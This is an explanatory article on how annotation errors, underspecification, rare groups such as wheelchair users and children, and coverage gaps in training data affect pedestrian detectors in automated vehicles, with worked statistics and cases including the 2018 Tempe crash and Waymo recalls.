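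Bounding boxes can also be wrong because a tired annotator draws them too small, or inconsistent because no rule covers a pedestrian whose lower body is behind a car. Suppose the person's whole body would fill a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but only the top 40 pixels are visible. One annotator marks the visible part and another estimates the whole body. The first box lies inside the second, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 1,600/4,000, or 0.4. Both annotators worked carefully, but their boxes do not count as marking the same person under the usual threshold of 0.5.

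Companies look for errors by checking a sample of the finished work. An annotation company's quality expert said that time pressure had reduced manual checks from 10% to 5%. In a batch of 1,000 images, this lowers the chance of catching a slip in a single image from 10% to 5%. If an error recurs in 40 images, the chance of sampling at least one of them falls only from about 99% to 87%. Errors from a missing rule tend to recur, so even a small sample should reveal them. But the reviewer works from the same guidelines as the annotators and may see nothing wrong with the van.

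Four experts reviewed the taxonomy by questionnaire: one from a carmaker, one from a direct supplier and two from companies further down the supply chain. They found it useful, and the carmaker's safety expert compared it to a "failure-mode catalogue", a list of the ways a product can fail. Their favourable opinions show that practitioners recognise the problems, but not that the taxonomy is complete. One of the four authors, Tommy Johansson, works for the annotation company Kognic, which gives the study access to daily practice but also links it to a business that sells careful annotation.

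### How much do annotators disagree?

To measure disagreement, a company can give the same images to two annotators and count how often their labels match. The raw share is misleading when one class is much more common than the other, because the two will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that interviewees mentioned, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators had distributed their labels at random, each in their usual proportions. In an invented example, two annotators sort 1,000 people into pedestrians and riders:

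| | Second annotator: pedestrian | Second annotator: rider |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: pedestrian | 860 | 40 |
| First annotator: rider | 40 | 60 |

The two annotators agree on 920 of 1,000 people, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.92. Each calls 90% of the people pedestrians, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then 0.10/0.18, or 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators agree on only 60 of the 140 people whom at least one of them calls a rider, so overall agreement can be 92% even when annotators agree on less than half the cases in one class.

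A high kappa does not prove that the labels are correct. If both annotators follow a guideline that mentions only persons on foot, they can agree perfectly and still leave every wheelchair user unmarked. Saeeda and colleagues note that rare and ambiguous scenes often have no definitive right answer to check the annotators' labels against. One interviewee, a quality expert, considered unambiguous annotation requirements impossible because images themselves are ambiguous.

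A single annotator does not provide a fixed standard either. In the web page experiment by Kulesza and others, people contradicted their own labels in 19% of cases. Misunderstandings between colleagues could not have caused this, so the contradictions must have come from slips or from a change in how people understood the categories. None of the Gothenburg interview studies measured how often annotators contradict themselves when labelling street scenes.

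### Labels that a model proposes

Drawing every box by hand is expensive, so annotation companies can have an existing network propose labels for people to correct. Interviewees in *RE for AI in Practice* supported using networks to help annotators, including foundation models (large networks trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks). They did not want the networks to replace annotators, particularly in safety-critical edge cases.

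The university researcher who gave the scooter example also reported that annotators trusted such tools too much and "rubber-stamped" the tools' labels. Saeeda and colleagues class this under bias-driven errors. They found fewer remarks about foundation models overlooking rare objects and about automated labelling carrying errors from one project to another.

Annotators who trust a network's labels too much can leave more errors than if they had labelled by hand. In a hypothetical example, an annotator working alone misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians. A network finds 920 of them, which leaves 80 for the annotator to add. An annotator who searches as carefully as before finds 95% of the 80, so only four remain unmarked. One who glances at the image and finds half leaves 40, still slightly fewer than without the network. One who finds only a quarter leaves 60, which is more than the 50 missed by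 hand.

The careful case is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the pedestrians the network misses are as easy to see as the others, but they are more likely to be far away, partly hidden or in the dark, where people miss them too. The errors also follow a pattern. If a company trained its labelling network on images in which nobody had marked people on scooters, the network will tend to propose no box for them, and the annotator has to notice that the box is missing. If the annotator doesn't add it, the rider is left unmarked in the new data set too.

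The evidence that annotators in car projects accept wrong proposals consists of a few interview remarks from 2024 and 2025. These remarks show that experts worry about the problem, but not how often it happens or whether the time saved allows enough extra checking to make up for it.

### A written specification for annotators

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose writing the missing rules down in two documents. The companies involved fill in the first, the Annotation Negotiation Card, together for each data set before annotation begins. It has six fields: the purpose of the system and the network; the operating conditions and the mix of examples; legal and ethical limits; tools, classes and delivery format; quality checks; and responsibility for changes to the guidelines.

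The second document contains the individual rules. Each follows a sentence template that builds on EARS and similar schemes: when something appears, in a certain context, the annotator shall do something, with an optional constraint. A rule for the half-hidden pedestrian could read:

> WHEN a pedestrian is partly hidden, IN an urban environment, the annotator SHALL draw a box around the estimated full body, WITH the lower edge at the estimated position of the feet.

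Every rule also has a reason, a test, an example picture and a link to the part of the card it derives from. This rule exists because software that predicts a person's path needs the position where the person touches the ground. The two annotators whose boxes had an IoU of 0.4 would draw roughly the same box if they followed the rule.

Peng and colleagues demonstrate the method on an emergency brake for city traffic, in a simplified example based on a published safety case. Their card defines a pedestrian as any live person on foot, including someone pushing a bicycle or scooter, and a rider as any person on a bicycle, electric scooter or skateboard. Wheelchair users count as riders but receive an extra label, because they usually move more slowly than other riders. According to the card, the distinction between pedestrians and riders matters because scooters are faster than walkers, so the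 car has to brake earlier.

The definition explains "on foot" as walking, running or standing, so a person lying in the road after a fall is neither a pedestrian nor a rider. Further rules could cover this case and people sitting on the kerb, but each one brings the document closer to the 140 pages that annotators should not have to read. A data scientist at a supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover every detail. Peng and colleagues respond with short, separate rules and an instruction to flag ambiguous images. Engineers and annotators then discuss the flagged images in a weekly call, but annotators can flag an image only if they notice that it is ambiguous.

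The example card also sets acceptance thresholds, including that annotators must find more than 99% of road users. A team audits 10% of the delivered images each week, or 100 out of 1,000. Suppose these images show 500 road users and three have no label. The measured recall is 99.4%, which passes, but with a sample this size the true figure could plausibly be as low as 98.5%. The card also requires that at least 10% of road users are in wheelchairs. If the sample contains 50 wheelchair users and all are labelled, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the annotators find more than about 94% of wheelchair users. These figures assume that the auditors overlook nobody.

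Peng and colleagues evaluated the method on paper, judging which parts of the two documents would counter each of the 44 listed causes of the 18 error types. The card addresses 29 causes and the rules address 18, with some overlap, and together they cover at least one cause of every error type. The researchers conclude that many errors come from a lack of agreement between companies rather than from poor execution. But the card may also address more causes because it is broader, with fields ranging from data protection to sensor calibration. A field for the mix of examples counts as a remedy for selection bias, whether or not the companies fill it in sensibly.

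The evaluation was not independent either, because Hina Saeeda and Eric Knauss co-authored both the taxonomy and the proposed remedy. The authors acknowledge that their judgements may be biased, and that the documents cannot prevent fatigue or excessive trust in tools. Project partners in the car industry gave positive informal feedback, but no annotation team had yet used the method in production. The researchers plan to hold expert workshops and then use the method in working annotation projects to measure its effect on the annotation process.

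## What happens in situations the training data left out?

Clearer rules for annotators help only with recorded images. A network trained only on summer images still gives an output in a snowstorm, because the function it learned has a value for every image, whether or not that value makes sense.

The sine curve used earlier shows why an ordinary test does not reveal the problem. Suppose the developers also measured x = 0.15 and kept that point for testing. The sine and the rival function with c = 5 differ by only 0.0003 there, so both pass, although they differ by 2.5 at x = 1. The test cannot distinguish them because its point lies among the training points, just as a test image from the same summer drives lies among the training images.

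### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much real networks differ in this way. They call a training pipeline (the data, network design and training program) underspecified if it can produce many networks that do about equally well on test images from the same source as the training images. Training then returns one of these networks more or less arbitrarily.

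For their main experiment on photographs, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting values. They also took a larger network, BiT, which had already been trained on a separate collection of images, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values.

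They then tested the networks on two kinds of unfamiliar image. One kind consisted of the ImageNet test photographs after a program had damaged them, for example by making the pixels coarser. The other came from ObjectNet, a crowdsourced collection that shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points:

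| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarser pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Average accuracy falls at least partly because a coarse or blurred image contains less information. That doesn't explain the growing spread between copies, because they all received the same damaged images. A developer would regard the 50 copies of ResNet-50 as interchangeable on ordinary photographs, but on coarse images, a spread of 2.4 points means that some copies get about 15% right and others about 24%. Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs doesn't help, since D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable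 correlation between that score and accuracy on the damaged images.

On ObjectNet the copies have similar scores but make different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 give different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of this disagreement follows from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because two wrong answers can also differ from each other. But the spread in accuracy on ObjectNet was also clearly larger than it would be if errors fell on the copies at random, so some copies are systematically better there than others. The spread on ordinary photographs was not clearly larger than random errors would produce.

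The pretrained BiT networks do better in every row, but their copies still differ, and on images with altered contrast they differ more than the copies of ResNet-50 do. Both designs classify whole photographs and date from 2020 or earlier, so their accuracies are outdated. The experiment is still useful for a pedestrian detector because it kept the data and the training program the same, and behaviour on unfamiliar images still changed.

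A medical experiment in the same paper involved a more everyday change in use. The researchers trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more from one another in how well they separated diseased from healthy eyes on the new camera's images than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

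Two of the ten copies had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types, meaning their stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. On the new camera, their calibration differed markedly. In a pedestrian detector, such a difference would affect the confidence threshold, which developers choose using familiar images. After a change of camera, the same threshold may discard many more detections of real people in one copy than in another.

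A third experiment gave weaker evidence. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types, and only one showed variation that chance did not easily explain (p = 0.03). Four independent checks would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

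### How an average hides wheelchair users

A situation can also appear in the training data too rarely to have much effect. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training pedestrians use wheelchairs, and each pedestrian contributes one term to the average loss. Raising the network's score for all 50 wheelchair users from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by 0.011, the same amount as raising the score for everybody else from 0.90 to 0.91.

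A large network can do both, and after long training it may give all 50 wheelchair users high scores. But deep networks can fit even random labels, so those scores may depend on details of those 50 people, such as a checked blanket, and not carry over to other wheelchair users.

The test score averages in the same way. Take a test set with the same proportions and a detector that misses 5% of most pedestrians but 60% of wheelchair users:

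| | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Other pedestrians | 9,950 | about 498 | 5% |
| All pedestrians | 10,000 | about 528 | 5.3% |

If the detector missed wheelchair users no more often than others, the overall miss rate would be 5.0%. With 10,000 pedestrians, chance alone can move a measured rate of 5% by 0.4 points in either direction, so nobody would notice the extra 0.3 points.

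The average can also lead developers to choose the wrong version. Suppose they train a new version that misses only 4.5% of the other pedestrians but all 50 wheelchair users. Its overall miss rate is 5.0%, so if they compare the two versions by this figure, they will replace the old one.

A separate miss rate for wheelchair users reveals the problem even though the sample is small. With 30 misses among 50 people, the true rate is probably between 46% and 72%, which is imprecise but far above 5%. Calculating this separate rate requires labels that show which of the 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, but an ordinary label gives only a box and the class "pedestrian". The rate also can't be calculated if the test set contains no wheelchair users.

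Gaps like these can occur without any mistake in data collection. Half a percent may be the true share of wheelchair users on the streets where the fleet recorded. Salay and Czarnecki point out that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rarer than others, and that conditions in use may drift away from the training data over time. For example, a data set recorded before rental scooters came to a city may no longer be representative.

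In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024), Sahu and Carlan, two engineers at the safety company Edge Case Research, therefore warn against assuming that a miss rate from a test set holds across the whole operational design domain. They recommend adding test images on which the component is likely to fail, so useful additions make the score worse at first. In the example, adding 950 wheelchair users, missed at the same rate as those already in the test set, would raise the overall miss rate from 5.3% to about 10.0%. The detector would be the same, and 10.0% would not be its miss rate on the street either, so the developers would still have to report the groups separately.

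### Children, and people seen from the side

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison for children and adults in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, running eight published detectors, already trained by other researchers, on street images from four test collections. The collections did not record age, so two annotators marked pedestrians as children or adults, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement on age, measured by kappa, was between 0.83 and 0.93. The comparison excluded people who were less than 50 pixels high or substantially hidden by other objects, so the results concern pedestrians who were comparatively easy to see.

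| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The first four detectors find many kinds of object, while the other four specialise in pedestrians. The figures do not rank the detectors fairly, because Li and colleagues did not count false alarms and a detector can miss fewer people by reporting more boxes. The specialised detectors, which look surprisingly poor, may therefore be better than their figures suggest. The comparison between children and adults is sounder, because each detector handled both groups with the same settings. All eight detectors missed a higher proportion of children than adults on all four collections, and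 the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. Cascade RCNN, which missed the fewest adults, missed children about five times as often.

An overall score would hide this too, because children make up only 2.9% of the people in the test images (591 children and 19,524 adults). Using the averages in the last row, the overall miss rate is 24.3%, only 0.6 percentage points above the rate for adults.

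The detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women by day, but 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women at night. The gender difference at night was significant for six of the eight detectors. A team that checked gender and time of day separately would have learned that detection is worse at night, but could have overlooked that it worsens more for women. However, combining categories soon leaves few examples in each group. The 63.2% miss rate for children at night is based on only about 70 children.

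The average miss rates for people with light and dark skin differed by less than half a percentage point, though three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. The researchers could make this comparison on only one of the four collections, which came from the United States.

The experiment does not establish that the detectors had seen too few children in training, because the 2.9% is the share of children in the test images, not the training data. Li and colleagues suggest size as another cause, since children are smaller and their boxes contain fewer pixels. They show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. Separating size from rarity would require comparing children with adults whose boxes are equally tall, or retraining a detector with more children to see whether the gap closes. More images of children would help if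 the cause is rarity, and a higher-resolution camera would help if it is size.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detectors of that time did clearly worse on children. Later detectors also perform unevenly. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested five specialised pedestrian detectors and three variants of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025. They grouped pedestrians by posture and compared recall between the groups. The detectors were biased against people with parallel legs, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side.

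The last group matters most for the automatic brake, because a person who crosses the road in front of a car usually has their side to the camera. Posture also shows how hard it is to list the relevant groups in advance, since a developer may think of children and wheelchair users but probably not of people with straight elbows. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share four detectors and both use images from the EuroCity Persons collection. The comparisons of children with adults and of different postures identify who is harder to detect, but they cannot by themselves show that examples were missing from the training data.

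### Ink marks and chest drains

A large set of examples can still leave a gap if they all share a feature that the network should not rely on. Suppose a training set shows 5,000 wheelchair users, but in every image someone stands behind the chair and pushes it. The network may learn to look for the standing person. It will then do well on test images from the same source but miss a wheelchair user who is alone. A count of wheelchair users in the training set would not reveal this gap, because the number is high.

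D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Winkler and others of a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn these marks around lesions they already considered cancerous. In actual use, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so it would have to work before anyone has drawn a mark.

Unlike the person behind the wheelchair, the ink may give the network information it could not get from the skin. A doctor may have judged the lesion partly by something that is not in the photograph, such as the patient's history. A network then has to use the ink to get the best test score. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Every well-trained copy of the network will have the same fault, and more images with ink will only strengthen it.

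In the wheelchair example, the image contains enough information to recognise the user. One network may rely on the person in the chair and another on the person behind it, and both can reach the same test score. This is another case of underspecification, and the random seed can determine which network the developers get. D'Amour and colleagues consider this the more typical case in perception, where the relevant part of the image is often enough to give the right answer. Images of wheelchair users travelling alone would distinguish between the two networks.

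Chest X-rays can have a similar problem. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on later X-rays. In an invented test set of 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 show a drain. A network that finds 95% of the cases with a drain and 50% of those without has an overall recall of 86%. But the patients with drains already have a diagnosis, and recall is only 50% for the patients the network is meant to help.

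Developers can look for such clues by changing one thing in an image and checking whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. If a developer digitally removes the ink, the diagnosis should stay the same, and if they remove the person behind the wheelchair, the detector should still find the person in it. Developers must already suspect a particular clue to use this method, because they have to choose what to remove.

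### Tempe, 2018

In experiments, researchers can choose the images and count the errors. After a road accident, it is harder to tell whether missing training data played a part, because the car also has software that predicts what other road users will do and software that decides how to respond. Either can fail even when perception works, and official records often describe the behaviour of the car as a whole.

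The best-known case is a collision in Tempe, Arizona, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to the summary of NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, an Uber test car struck a woman at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 while its automated driving system was in control. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The woman, Elaine Herzberg, died. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes her as a 49-year-old pedestrian walking a bicycle about 120 metres from an intersection.

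The news site Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators' main finding about the software: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and the NTSB linked these changes to the software's failure to predict her path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely and avoid a collision. The local police had determined that the operator was watching a television programme.

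The NTSB's finding describes a missing requirement. In the formula D, S ⊨ R, the design depended on an assumption D about where people cross that was false on that road. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also cite the collision as one of the most notable examples of failure in specifying safety requirements. Unlike a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, the statement that people may cross anywhere is easy to write in plain words, and a reviewer could have noticed that it was missing.

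The changing classifications might also have come from missing data, such as too few training images of people pushing bicycles at night, or from inconsistent labels, if some annotators had marked such people as pedestrians and others as cyclists. Neither appears in the NTSB's quoted findings, so they support no conclusion about the training data. More images would not have been enough, because even if the network had recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout, the system's design made no provision for a pedestrian at that spot.

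### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, has since recalled its cars' software several times. In the United States, a manufacturer that conducts a recall describes the defect in a report to NHTSA. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its reports on the recalls involving school buses and flooded roads, so the explanation has to come from the descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

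NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo cars. Some had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted the arm. Waymo had designed the software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. This version could treat a car waiting for a bus as impeding it, and drive the car on to clear the way.

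Waymo's description fits a conflict between two requirements, to wait for the bus and to stay out of its way, with no reliable rule for which comes first. The remedy also fits this explanation, because Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying put. Waymo does not mention training data, and nothing in its account suggests that the car failed to recognise the bus, since it was yielding to the bus when it made the mistake. The new prediction method may have been learned, but Waymo does not say so in the report.

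The update reached all the cars by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy. NHTSA therefore later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked and what caused the later incidents. The conflict between the two requirements may explain only some of the violations. A recognition problem could be among the other causes, though nobody has established one.

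According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The fault was in how the car responded to the hazard, and Waymo does not say whether the software lacked a requirement to stop or failed to meet one.

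The recall covers 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, but Waymo's chronology lists only this one event. A fault can apparently go unnoticed for years if the situation that exposes it is rare enough. As a temporary remedy, Waymo excluded conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads from the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes. This is the same step as restricting the simple automatic brake to dry roads.

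A collision led to another recall, this one involving police officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Training data could easily lack such an unusual sequence of events. But the car also needs a rule for how long an instruction remains valid when it can no longer see the person who gave it. The article does not show whether such data or such a rule was missing.

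Only the recall over motorway construction zones lists failed recognition as a possible cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars may enter such zones at speed because they wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards "and/or" fail to recognise the zone. The first explanation is about priorities, as with the school buses, and the second is about perception. The "and/or" leaves open whether perception failed in all, some or none of the incidents.

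The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 incidents on three days: one in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Such clusters are plausible when a whole fleet runs the same software, because a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Human drivers' mistakes are not linked in this way. Because the fleet's errors can cluster, an average error rate per mile is a poor guide to what happens on a day when the fleet meets a situation it cannot handle.

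If the cars did fail to recognise the construction zones, the training data may have contained too few closures of that type. Annotators may have labelled cones and barriers inconsistently, or the software may have detected every cone without recognising that together they marked a closed lane. Waymo's description of the defect does not distinguish between these possibilities.

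## How can one tell how much is missing, and can the gaps be filled?

A developer who suspects that a training set shows too few closed motorway lanes can count the examples. Estimating how much else is missing is harder, because nobody has anticipated some of the missing situations. Engineers have several measures for estimating this, but each depends on an assumption that road data can violate.

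### Eight attributes with four values each

Developers need a list of conditions before they can count them, and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) suggests deriving it from the operational design domain (ODD). The conditions in the ODD become attributes, and every image gets a value for each attribute. Suppose a team chooses eight attributes with four values each. For example, weather can be clear, rain, fog or snow, and a pedestrian can be on foot, on crutches, in a wheelchair or pushing something. The eight attributes then have 4⁸, or 65,536, possible combinations of values. Even 100,000 images will not contain them all, because most will show common conditions.

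Testers therefore count smaller combinations. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a data set D as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t values that occur in the data and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. The word "valid" lets the team strike out impossible combinations. For example, *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) excludes overtaking on a road with only one lane. If all combinations in the example are valid, the numbers are:

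| Type of combination | Number in total | Number in one image |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs (two attributes) | 448 | 28 |
| Triples (three attributes) | 3,584 | 56 |
| Full combinations (all eight) | 65,536 | 1 |

A data set with 403 of the 448 pairs has 90% pair coverage, but it may still lack most of the full combinations. Each image contains 28 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could contain every pair and still lack more than 99.9% of the full combinations.

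A data set can have high pair coverage and still lack a whole condition. If it lacks only the 28 pairs that combine snow with the values of the other seven attributes, its coverage is 94%. Adding four snow images that differ from one another in all seven other attributes would raise this to 100%, but a network is unlikely to learn what pedestrians look like in snow from four images.

In ordinary software, testing each combination of a few inputs once may well be enough. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures. A programming fault usually shows up every time its combination occurs, so one test is enough to find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a network learns from repetition, so a combination that occurs only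 once in the training data may not influence it at all. They therefore record how often each combination occurs as well as whether it occurs.

Coverage also depends on what the list's writers included. Sahu and Carlan measured pair coverage for RailSem19, a collection of images taken from trains and trams, and found 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%. The list of weather conditions contained sun, rain and cloud but no fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the average IoU of the network that marks the track in each image, calculated over areas of pixels rather than boxes, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

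*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness. Coverage is whether the collected scenarios include all relevant aspects of the ODD, and completeness is whether the driving data contain all the ODD's relevant details. Coverage can be high even when completeness is poor, as in the railway images.

### Scene types that appear only once

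I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to their work on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose a team sorts 100,000 recorded scenes into types, and 300 of the types occur exactly once. The estimate is then 300/100,000, so about 0.3% of future scenes will belong to types missing from the recordings. A fleet that encounters 10,000 scenes a day would see about 30 of these daily.

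Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short derivation. Remove one scene from the 100,000 and check whether the other 99,999 include its type. They do not if the type occurred only once, which is true of 300 scenes. Each removed scene stands in for the next scene on the road, so 0.3% is a reasonable forecast of how often the next scene will be new. (Strictly, the forecast is for a sample of 99,999 scenes, which makes no practical difference here.)

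The forecast holds only if future scenes come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If a fleet records from May to September, a low estimate may be correct for the following summer, but it does not apply to January. The scenes must also be independent. If the team counts every video frame as a separate scene, an event that happened once will be counted dozens of times. No type will then occur exactly once, and the estimate will drop to zero. The team can avoid this by counting each encounter once, however many frames it lasts.

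Good and Turing's formula estimates only the total probability of everything unseen, a limitation that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes about such results in general. The 0.3% might be unfamiliar advertising balloons, which hardly matter for automatic braking, or children on toy tractors, who do matter.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the team treats every image as its own type, all 100,000 types occur once and the estimate is 100%. If it uses only "day" and "night", the estimate is zero.

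In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this dependence with recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. They estimate the share of poorly represented states by adding up the probability of all states that have fewer than a chosen number of examples. Sorting the recordings by activity produced 14 states. Adding sensor tilt raised the number to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. The estimated share grew with each refinement, although the recordings stayed the same.

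With a still finer division of another set of sensor recordings, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they interpret the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning. A simpler explanation is that both data sets were small and finely divided. The calculation also uses each state's observed frequency as its probability, which gives states with no examples a value of zero. The 95% therefore leaves out the unseen states that the Good–Turing estimate is for.

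### How many scenes make a catalogue complete?

The choice of categories has a similar effect on road data. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used drone footage of German motorways. A neural network sorted 9,841 scenes of three seconds each into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The researchers then imagined one further category that nobody had seen yet. They simulated drawing scenes at random until every category had turned up, including the imaginary one. The table gives the number of scenes that was enough in 95% of the simulations:

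| Known categories | New category is 0.1% of scenes | 0.01% of scenes | 0.001% of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

By the 0.1% standard, the 9,841 scenes are enough for a catalogue of 64 categories but far too few for one of 128. The jump in the number of scenes needed probably comes from known categories that contain only a scene or two. A category seen once in 9,841 scenes has a measured frequency of about 0.01%, so finding it again takes about as many scenes as finding an equally rare new one. In the last column, the imaginary category is much rarer than any known one, and the size of the catalogue hardly matters.

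These figures do not show how much driving a real catalogue needs. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the scenes so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, unlike on a motorway. They also ran 100,000 simulations where their formula required trillions, and they describe the results as approximate. They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Too few categories group dissimilar scenes together, while too many increase the amount of data needed.

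### No failures in n cases

All three figures in the last column are close to 300,000, which is 3 divided by 0.00001. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n participants had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n when n is above 30.

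If a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, its chance of missing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher miss rate, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one miss.

If a detector finds all 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, its miss rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But if only 50 of those pedestrians use wheelchairs, the limit for wheelchair users is 3/50, or 6%. A detector that misses 5% of wheelchair users still has an 8% chance of finding all 50. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the same rule to subgroups of patients. To show a miss rate below 0.03% for wheelchair users, developers would need to test the detector on 10,000 of them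 without a miss. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of pedestrians, an ordinary fleet would have to record two million pedestrians to find that many.

The cases must also be independent. Fifty images of one wheelchair user, taken within five seconds, provide little more evidence than a single image. If the system misses one case, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the developers need 58% more cases to support the same claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models road tests whose outcomes may be correlated, and likewise finds that each additional failure significantly increases the testing needed.

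A passed test may also reflect how the developers tuned the system. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who calibrate a system to pass a zero-failure test. The developers of a pedestrian detector could lower its confidence threshold until it finds all 50 wheelchair users, so the test also needs a limit on false alarms.

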